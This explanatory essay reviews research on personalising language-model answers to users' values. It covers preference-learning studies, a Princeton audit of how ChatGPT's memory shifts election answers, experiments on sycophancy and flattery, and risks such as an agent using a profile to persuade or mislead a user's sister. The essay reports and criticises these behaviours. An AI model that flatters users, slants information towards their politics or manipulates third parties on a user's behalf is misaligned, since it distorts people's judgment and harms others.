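Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, give a larger estimate of what personal information is worth. They used about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, to estimate how much people value accuracy, 13 features of style such as length and tables, and differences between models, and how widely these tastes vary. They then simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from that range, and let a system choose for them among ten models' answers to each of 4,916 prompts.

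Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average score, so the researchers used its answers as the baseline. A system that chose based on the prompt alone had a predicted win rate of 54% against that baseline. A system that also used information about the user's tastes had a predicted win rate of 65%, and that information accounted for 69% of its total gain in utility.

The 65% figure is for a system that knows each user's tastes perfectly and can generate ten answers before showing one. With 10 simulated comparisons per user instead of perfect knowledge, the system closed 29% of the gap between the two systems. With 40, it closed 58% and won 60% of the time. When it had to choose a model before generating any answers, it won only 54% of the time with 40 comparisons. Describing the user's known tastes to Gemini in plain language took less computation and won 68% of the time. However, 42% of that improvement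 came from links, which raise the calculated score whether or not they work.

No real person voted on any of the chosen answers. The simulation also assumes that differences between votes are lasting differences between people. Fradkin and colleagues estimate, for example, that 42% of users prefer an answer without a table. But their method treats each vote as if it came from a different person, so the votes would look the same if every user preferred no table 42% of the time. A user's history would then be useless for predicting that user's next choice. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so 65% is best read as an upper estimate. The assumption also helps explain why the gain is so much larger than in PRISM, where researchers could check predictions against the same people's other choices.

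### What a record of choices leaves out

People can choose only among the answers they see. If a user wants advice grounded in their faith but both answers are secular, they may pick the shorter one, and the system will learn that they like short answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested how much this affects training. They had a language model stand in for a user who prioritized a given value, such as tradition, and choose the answer to each PRISM question that best expressed that value. They then trained other models on these choices. When the choices were among PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the trained models expressed the value hardly more than before. When the choices were among four answers that a single model had written to represent diverse values, the trained models expressed the value better than they had before training about 70% to 90% of the time. The same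 model made the choices in both cases, so the difference came from the answers it chose from.

The researchers used this method of generating answers to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. The typical participant made 67 comparisons, more than three times as many as in PRISM. If traditional answers were as common in PRISM as in the ordinary sets described earlier, and as common in Community Alignment as in the deliberately diverse sets, a typical participant would have seen a traditional answer about 3 times in PRISM and about 40 times in Community Alignment. Community Alignment is therefore a fairer test of personal reward models.

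People may also choose an answer without endorsing it. Arena lets people reject both answers, and they did so in 15% of votes. A system that recorded only the better of two answers would have counted each of these votes as a preference. Clicks are even weaker evidence. Someone who keeps opening answers about care homes may do so out of guilt, and may not want a system to conclude that they favour a care home. Reasons can help to distinguish choices that reflect a person's values from those that don't, and Community Alignment includes a written explanation for 44% of its comparisons.

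Finally, preferences drift while a system is learning them. A user who rates one answer a week needs about nine months to supply 40 ratings. Suppose their taste for detailed answers has a 5% chance of reversing each month. After nine months, there is only a 69% chance that their first rating matches their current taste. The system could give old ratings less weight, but it would then have less data. Researchers cannot measure this drift if they train and test a model on votes from one sitting, as most of the Arena votes that can be linked to the same person are. They would need to repeat the same comparisons with the same people over months. The kidney study did this over about two weeks.

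### Values or style

Most of what these systems have learned from choices between chatbot answers looks like style. Fradkin and colleagues attribute nearly all the gain from describing a user's tastes to preferences about links, emoji, tables and length. Their model did not measure the values an answer expresses, so it could not have detected preferences about values. But the stable individual tastes that other researchers found in PRISM also mainly concerned length. Almost any two answers differ in length, but few pairs differ clearly in values, so a small set of comparisons will usually contain much more information about a person's preferred length than about their values.

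Giving a model more information about a user does not always change the substance of its answers. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes answers in which a model added details such as the user's occupation or mood to a standard definition but left the content almost unchanged. In tests reported in *PersonaFeedback* (2025), models that retrieved relevant information about a user did no better at personalisation than models with no such information.

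A stricter test would use answers of equal length, format and quality that differ only in the values behind them, on a topic the person had not rated before. If someone's choices about work and money predicted whether they would have a parent move in with them, the system would have learned something more general than which kinds of answers the person likes. The values survey described earlier comes close to such a test, because 200 of a person's answers helped considerably in predicting the rest.

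People's direct answers about their values therefore help predict their answers to other questions about values. Ratings of chatbot answers are easier to collect but have so far helped little with such predictions. A system would probably learn more about the user with the ageing parent by asking whether the old promise about care homes still matters to them than by collecting dozens of their ratings of answers on other subjects.

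## What personalised values do to users and to other people

A chatbot that learns a user puts independence first can give them better advice about an ageing parent. It can also use this knowledge to tell the user what they hope to hear, or to help a care-home company find the argument most likely to persuade them.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, listed such risks before the main public chatbots adapted to individual users, and revised the list in 2024. Many of the entries were therefore predictions. Five of them bear most directly on values:

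- **Reinforced bias.** A system that learns from what a user liked gives them more of the same, so the range of answers may keep narrowing.
- **Dependence.** A more useful or sympathetic chatbot is harder to put down, and a company that earns money from attention has little reason to discourage heavy use.
- **Loss of privacy.** Personalisation requires personal data, some of it intimate.
- **Polarisation.** If people with opposing views receive different accounts of the same events, they share less common ground.
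- **Misuse.** Fraudsters, advertisers and political campaigns could exploit what a system knows about a person.

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some support to the predictions about bias, dependence and polarisation. On privacy, they show how much a chatbot can infer about its user, but they do not show that this causes harm. The warning about misuse rests on an argument from targeted advertising.

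### Election answers with memory on and off

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project, is the most realistic test of reinforced bias. Most earlier audits queried models through developer interfaces, which lack a user's history. The Princeton researchers instead recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races (Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine) in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections.

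Participants first reported their party, ideology and voting intentions, which the researchers never passed to ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent questions through each person's ChatGPT account about the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. It sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers drew on memory.

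The repetition matters because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing else changes. Suppose the two answers with memory score 1 and 0.5, and the two without it score 0 and −0.5. Answers from different settings differ by 1.0 on average, while answers from the same setting differ by 0.5. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves a difference of 0.5 due to memory.

By this measure, memory changed the slant of answers by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, with the largest changes on news questions. Memory also moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. The judges found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 voting-advice answers. Both came with memory on, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time if memory made no difference.

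The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. In a Nieman Lab summary, Tameez (2026) quotes them as finding that answers with memory were also 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

The researchers warn that the analysis is preliminary and the numbers may change. The effect of personalisation could be larger than measured, because models often have access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

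A shift of 0.10 standard deviations is about 0.08 points on the scale, equivalent to one answer in twelve moving by a full point while the rest stay the same. Few readers would notice it. Individual answers sometimes changed much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off, but with memory on the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug costs got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. This second answer moved towards both the user's party and neutrality, so a shift to the user's side does not always make an answer less balanced.

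If both parties have similar numbers of users, shifts in opposite directions would largely cancel out in an election result. They could still increase polarisation, because they widen the gap between what Democrats and Republicans read by about 0.20 standard deviations. One such answer is unlikely to change anyone's mind, but a person who asks about the news every day might read thousands of them. The audit measured answers, not opinions, so it does not show whether this exposure has any effect.

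### Agreement with the user

Memory can also make a chatbot less willing to criticise its user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students in the United States use a chatbot for two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then took ten Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They rewrote the posts as requests for advice and gave them to five models, with and without the students' data. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

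| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | **+45** |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |

For three models, a memory profile (a summary of the user drawn from the same conversations) had a far larger effect than the conversations themselves. However, models that received a profile were also told to personalise their answers, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information in the profile.

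Two other results support that reading. Adding unrelated, machine-written conversations that contained nothing about the user raised sycophancy in three models by 5 to 15 points. In the two models the researchers could check, sycophancy did not depend significantly on how accurately the model had judged the student's personality. Knowing a person well does not seem to make a model flatter them, so a developer might reduce flattery by changing the instructions while keeping the profile.

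In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine leading models on advice, moral judgments and debates. Personalisation made the models more emotionally aligned with users, but its effect on the models' independence of judgment depended on the role they were playing.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, some of whom discussed conflicts from their own lives, sycophantic answers made people more convinced that they were right, less willing to repair the conflict, and more eager to use the model again. The last result supports the prediction about dependence, although wanting to return to a chatbot falls far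 short of being unable to do without it.

According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*, participants also often failed to recognise the flattery and described the models as fair and honest. A warmer tone did not change the flattery's effect, which came from the approval itself. Participants trusted advice more when they believed a human had written it, but flattery influenced their choices just as much when they believed a machine had.

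Flattery can affect political opinions as well. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments in which Americans discussed topics such as gun control, abortion and immigration with chatbots, some of which were instructed to validate the user's opinions. Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise* reports that, among the roughly 3,000 participants, the validating chatbots made people's beliefs more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves higher on intelligence and empathy. Disagreeable chatbots did not make beliefs less extreme, and people enjoyed them less, so a developer cannot solve the problem just by making models disagree with users.

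These experiments tested deliberate flattery, which is much stronger than the shift in the Princeton audit. They show that a chatbot can polarise its users, but they don't show that ordinary memory has this effect.

### Respect and flattery

Jain and colleagues also studied "perspective sycophancy", in which a model presents information from the user's point of view. Students rated how closely short explanations of government policies matched their own politics. Giving the model a student's conversations made no significant difference on average, but the match improved when the model could infer the student's views. With a very accurate inference, the match was a quarter to half a point closer on a four-point scale than with no inference.

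A supporter of personalised alignment could count this mirroring as a success, because steerable pluralism requires a model to answer from a specified perspective. Jain and colleagues accept that deciding when mirroring becomes excessive is a normative judgment. Jain also says in MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that developers can personalise models in many ways without making them overly agreeable.

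Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system aims to reflect a user's priorities without maximising agreement with the user's decisions. A profile of what matters to a user does not establish that their plan serves those values, that their facts are right, or that the plan is fair to others.

Suppose a user who values independence most has decided to move a reluctant parent into a care home, and plans to tell them only on the day of the move. A respectful answer would accept that the user need not give up their own life, and would look for arrangements that protect it. It would also say that hiding the move would wrong the parent, who has a claim to independence too. A flattering answer would instead congratulate the user on setting a healthy boundary.

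A developer could test for the difference by keeping the profile the same and reversing the plan, so that the user now intends to give up their job and take the parent in. A flattering assistant would approve of this plan too, while a respectful one would point out that it conflicts with what the user has said matters most and ask whether their priorities have changed, since the profile may be wrong.

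The developer could then keep the plan the same and change the profile. A user who puts family duty first should get more encouragement to take the parent in. But both answers should give the same cost for home nursing and the same description of the parent's medical needs.

Jain and colleagues' test treats the verdict of a Reddit forum as correct, but someone who puts their career first may sincerely reject that verdict. If an answer finds no fault with them, it is hard to tell whether it is flattery or a faithful application of their values. The forum's members are in effect the test's reference population, though nobody chose them to represent the public. This matters little when the user has lied or been cruel, which nearly everyone condemns, but more in a dispute about how much an adult child owes a parent.

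### What a profile offers to a persuader

A profile of a user's values helps salespeople as well as advisers. A care-home company with access to such profiles could tell a user who values security that their parent might fall with nobody there to help, and tell a user who values independence that they have a right to their own life. Both messages may be true, but the company would be using them to sell the same room. Without the profiles, it would have to guess which message to send to whom.

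Kirk and colleagues warn that advertisers, political campaigns and fraudsters could all use personalised models to influence people, and that this influence does more damage when people are unaware of it. It is also hard for outsiders to detect, because journalists can't examine a suggestion made in a private conversation as they can an advertisement on a billboard. The company that runs the chatbot may also try to persuade users if it makes money from advertising or from the time people spend using it.

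Declining to fill in a questionnaire gives users only limited privacy, because models can infer some users' views from their conversations. Jain and colleagues studied students' conversations from two weeks of ordinary use, much of it about coursework and everyday tasks. From these conversations, GPT 4.1 Mini could describe the political views of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 could do so for 45%.

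Inferences about users' values can also be wrong. Kirk and colleagues (2023) criticise an earlier system that inferred from "I miss my mum" that the speaker valued benevolence. It also inferred that a parent who made their daughter sleep in her own bed valued power and conformity.

Users have more control over a written profile, which they can read and delete, than over a model trained on their data. Kirk and colleagues doubt that users could enforce their right under European law to have their data forgotten once a company has trained a model on it. This is a reason to prefer written profiles even if a trained model would be slightly more accurate. Neither form protects other people mentioned in the conversations. A user who asks about a parent's care may reveal the parent's diagnosis and a sister's debts without asking either of them.

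### Agents that act on other people

A chatbot's advice affects other people only if the user acts on it. Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse carry out tasks for their users, so an agent acting on one person's values can directly affect people who do not share them.

Suppose a brother's agent is personalised to his values, which put independence first. It books a visit to a care home and emails his sister a proposal for dividing the cost, using what he has told it about her to choose the arguments. Every step could match his values perfectly. If the sister has her own agent, the two agents might bargain on fairly equal terms. If she cannot afford one, she has to negotiate alone against a system that has a good deal of information about her. Kirk and colleagues list unequal access to personalised models among the risks to society, and agents make this disadvantage more direct.

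Learning the brother's values more accurately would not help his sister and could make matters worse for her. The usual tests of personalisation would not reveal this problem, because they measure only how well a system matches its user. A better test for agents would include asking the sister and the parent whether the agent had treated them honestly and fairly.

When an AI agent acts for a man in a family decision, his values can reasonably determine what it tries to achieve for him, such as an arrangement that leaves his evenings free. They don't give him the authority to have it mislead his sister or disregard his parent's wishes. Norms for the agent's role, like those Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose for AI systems in general, could govern how it treats other people, whatever its user prefers.

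### Personalisation within bounds

Kirk and colleagues' answer to these risks is the three-tier scheme described earlier, in which the law comes first, company rules second and the user's choices third. The 2023 version also assigns responsibility for each tier:

| Tier | Who is responsible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limits | The company that provides the model | No threats of violence |
| Optional rules | That company, or one that builds a product with the model | Several viewpoints on contested topics |
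| Personal choices | The user | A blunt or gentle tone |

The optional rules can be restrictions, which forbid something, or requirements, which make a model do something. Requirements are particularly useful against flattery. A company could let users decide how much weight to give their own independence, but require any advice about a dependent adult to consider that person's wishes. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a model should mostly refuse requests that break the legal limits, but could respond with a warning or an offer of support when a request conflicts with an optional rule. Users could freely choose features such as tone and reading level, which pose little risk to others.

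Developers' published rules follow a similar pattern. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's fixed rules override instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those instructions override the user's. Users can change many defaults, but under the same document models should not be sycophantic. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, the company sets the outer limits for its model Claude, businesses can adjust its behaviour within those limits, and users can adjust it further where the business allows, for example by asking for harsh feedback. Claude should not deceive or harm third parties on a user's behalf, which would protect the sister from some of what her brother's agent might do.

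Such rules are difficult to enforce when a model behaves differently for each user and keeps changing. An auditor who tests a new account won't see the answers that someone gets after two years of conversations. The Princeton researchers dealt with this by using people's own accounts, but they needed volunteers. If a model's weights are public, anyone with enough skill and computing power can also run a version without the limits.

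### Who sets the bounds

In their 2023 paper, Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully specified which principles determine whether a rule belongs in the first or second tier of their three-tier scheme. In their 2024 paper, they suggest how several philosophers might approach the question of where to set limits. John Stuart Mill's harm principle would permit personalisation that harms nobody else. John Rawls might defend a right to have one's politics represented, as long as this did not threaten social stability. Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas might require personal choices to serve the common good.

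These principles can conflict. Suppose a user wants election news written from their own party's perspective. Mill's principle would probably allow it, since one person's reading habits rarely harm others. Someone who stresses the common good could object that democratic debate suffers if millions make the same choice.

Companies currently make most of these decisions, and their interests do not always match the public's. Flattery increases satisfaction and repeat use, according to PsyPost's report on experiments by Cheng and colleagues, so a company that restricts it may lose users to a competitor.

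Individual users cannot settle the matter either. The brother has no right to waive a rule that protects his sister, and the siblings may disagree about what the rule should be. Suppose 60% of the public want every chatbot to mention opposing views on political questions, and 40% do not. A general requirement would override the 40%. Leaving the choice to each user would give the 60% no say over what other people read, which may be what they care about most. Sen's theorem describes this kind of conflict.

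People therefore have to set the bounds collectively, which raises the same questions about voting rules and representation as a single shared model does. Public procedures like those used to choose a model's principles could help. Even if the brother and sister never agree about what they owe their parent, they could easily agree that neither of their agents should lie to the other.

### Influence without a profile

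Removing the user's profile would not make a chatbot neutral. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report on a test by the design studio Convovo. The studio told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. SpaceXAI's Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time. Local opinion made only a limited difference, since GPT still chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

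OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Princeton audit supports this objection, because ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate in that audit. But a milder slant in a shared model could still matter, because it would push all users in the same direction. In an election, that could have more effect than shifts towards each user's own party, which partly cancel out.

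A system that adapts to group labels can reinforce a user's politics, much as memory does, and may also attribute opinions to people who don't hold them. Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT study of about 16 million chatbot responses about elections, in which models changed their answers to varying degrees when users said things like "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic".

Another defence of personalisation is that people are entitled to advice on their own terms. They already choose doctors, religious leaders and newspapers that share their outlook. A devout user who asks about an ageing parent may want advice that treats religious duty as a given, and a secular answer would not seem neutral to that user. Kirk and colleagues make a related point about autonomy, comparing personalised models to social media where users control what they see, apart from the most harmful and illegal content.

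This defence is strongest when someone has asked for a particular perspective on a decision about their own life. It applies less well to the Princeton results, because the participants asked factual questions as well as questions about how to vote, and had not requested partisan answers. ChatGPT users also cannot easily tell when memory has changed the emphasis of an answer, whereas people who buy a partisan newspaper usually know it is partisan.

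Jain and colleagues suggest showing the memory profile in the conversation, marking which details influenced each answer, and letting users control how much the answers are personalised. A user could then use their profile for advice about their parent and turn it off when asking about an election.
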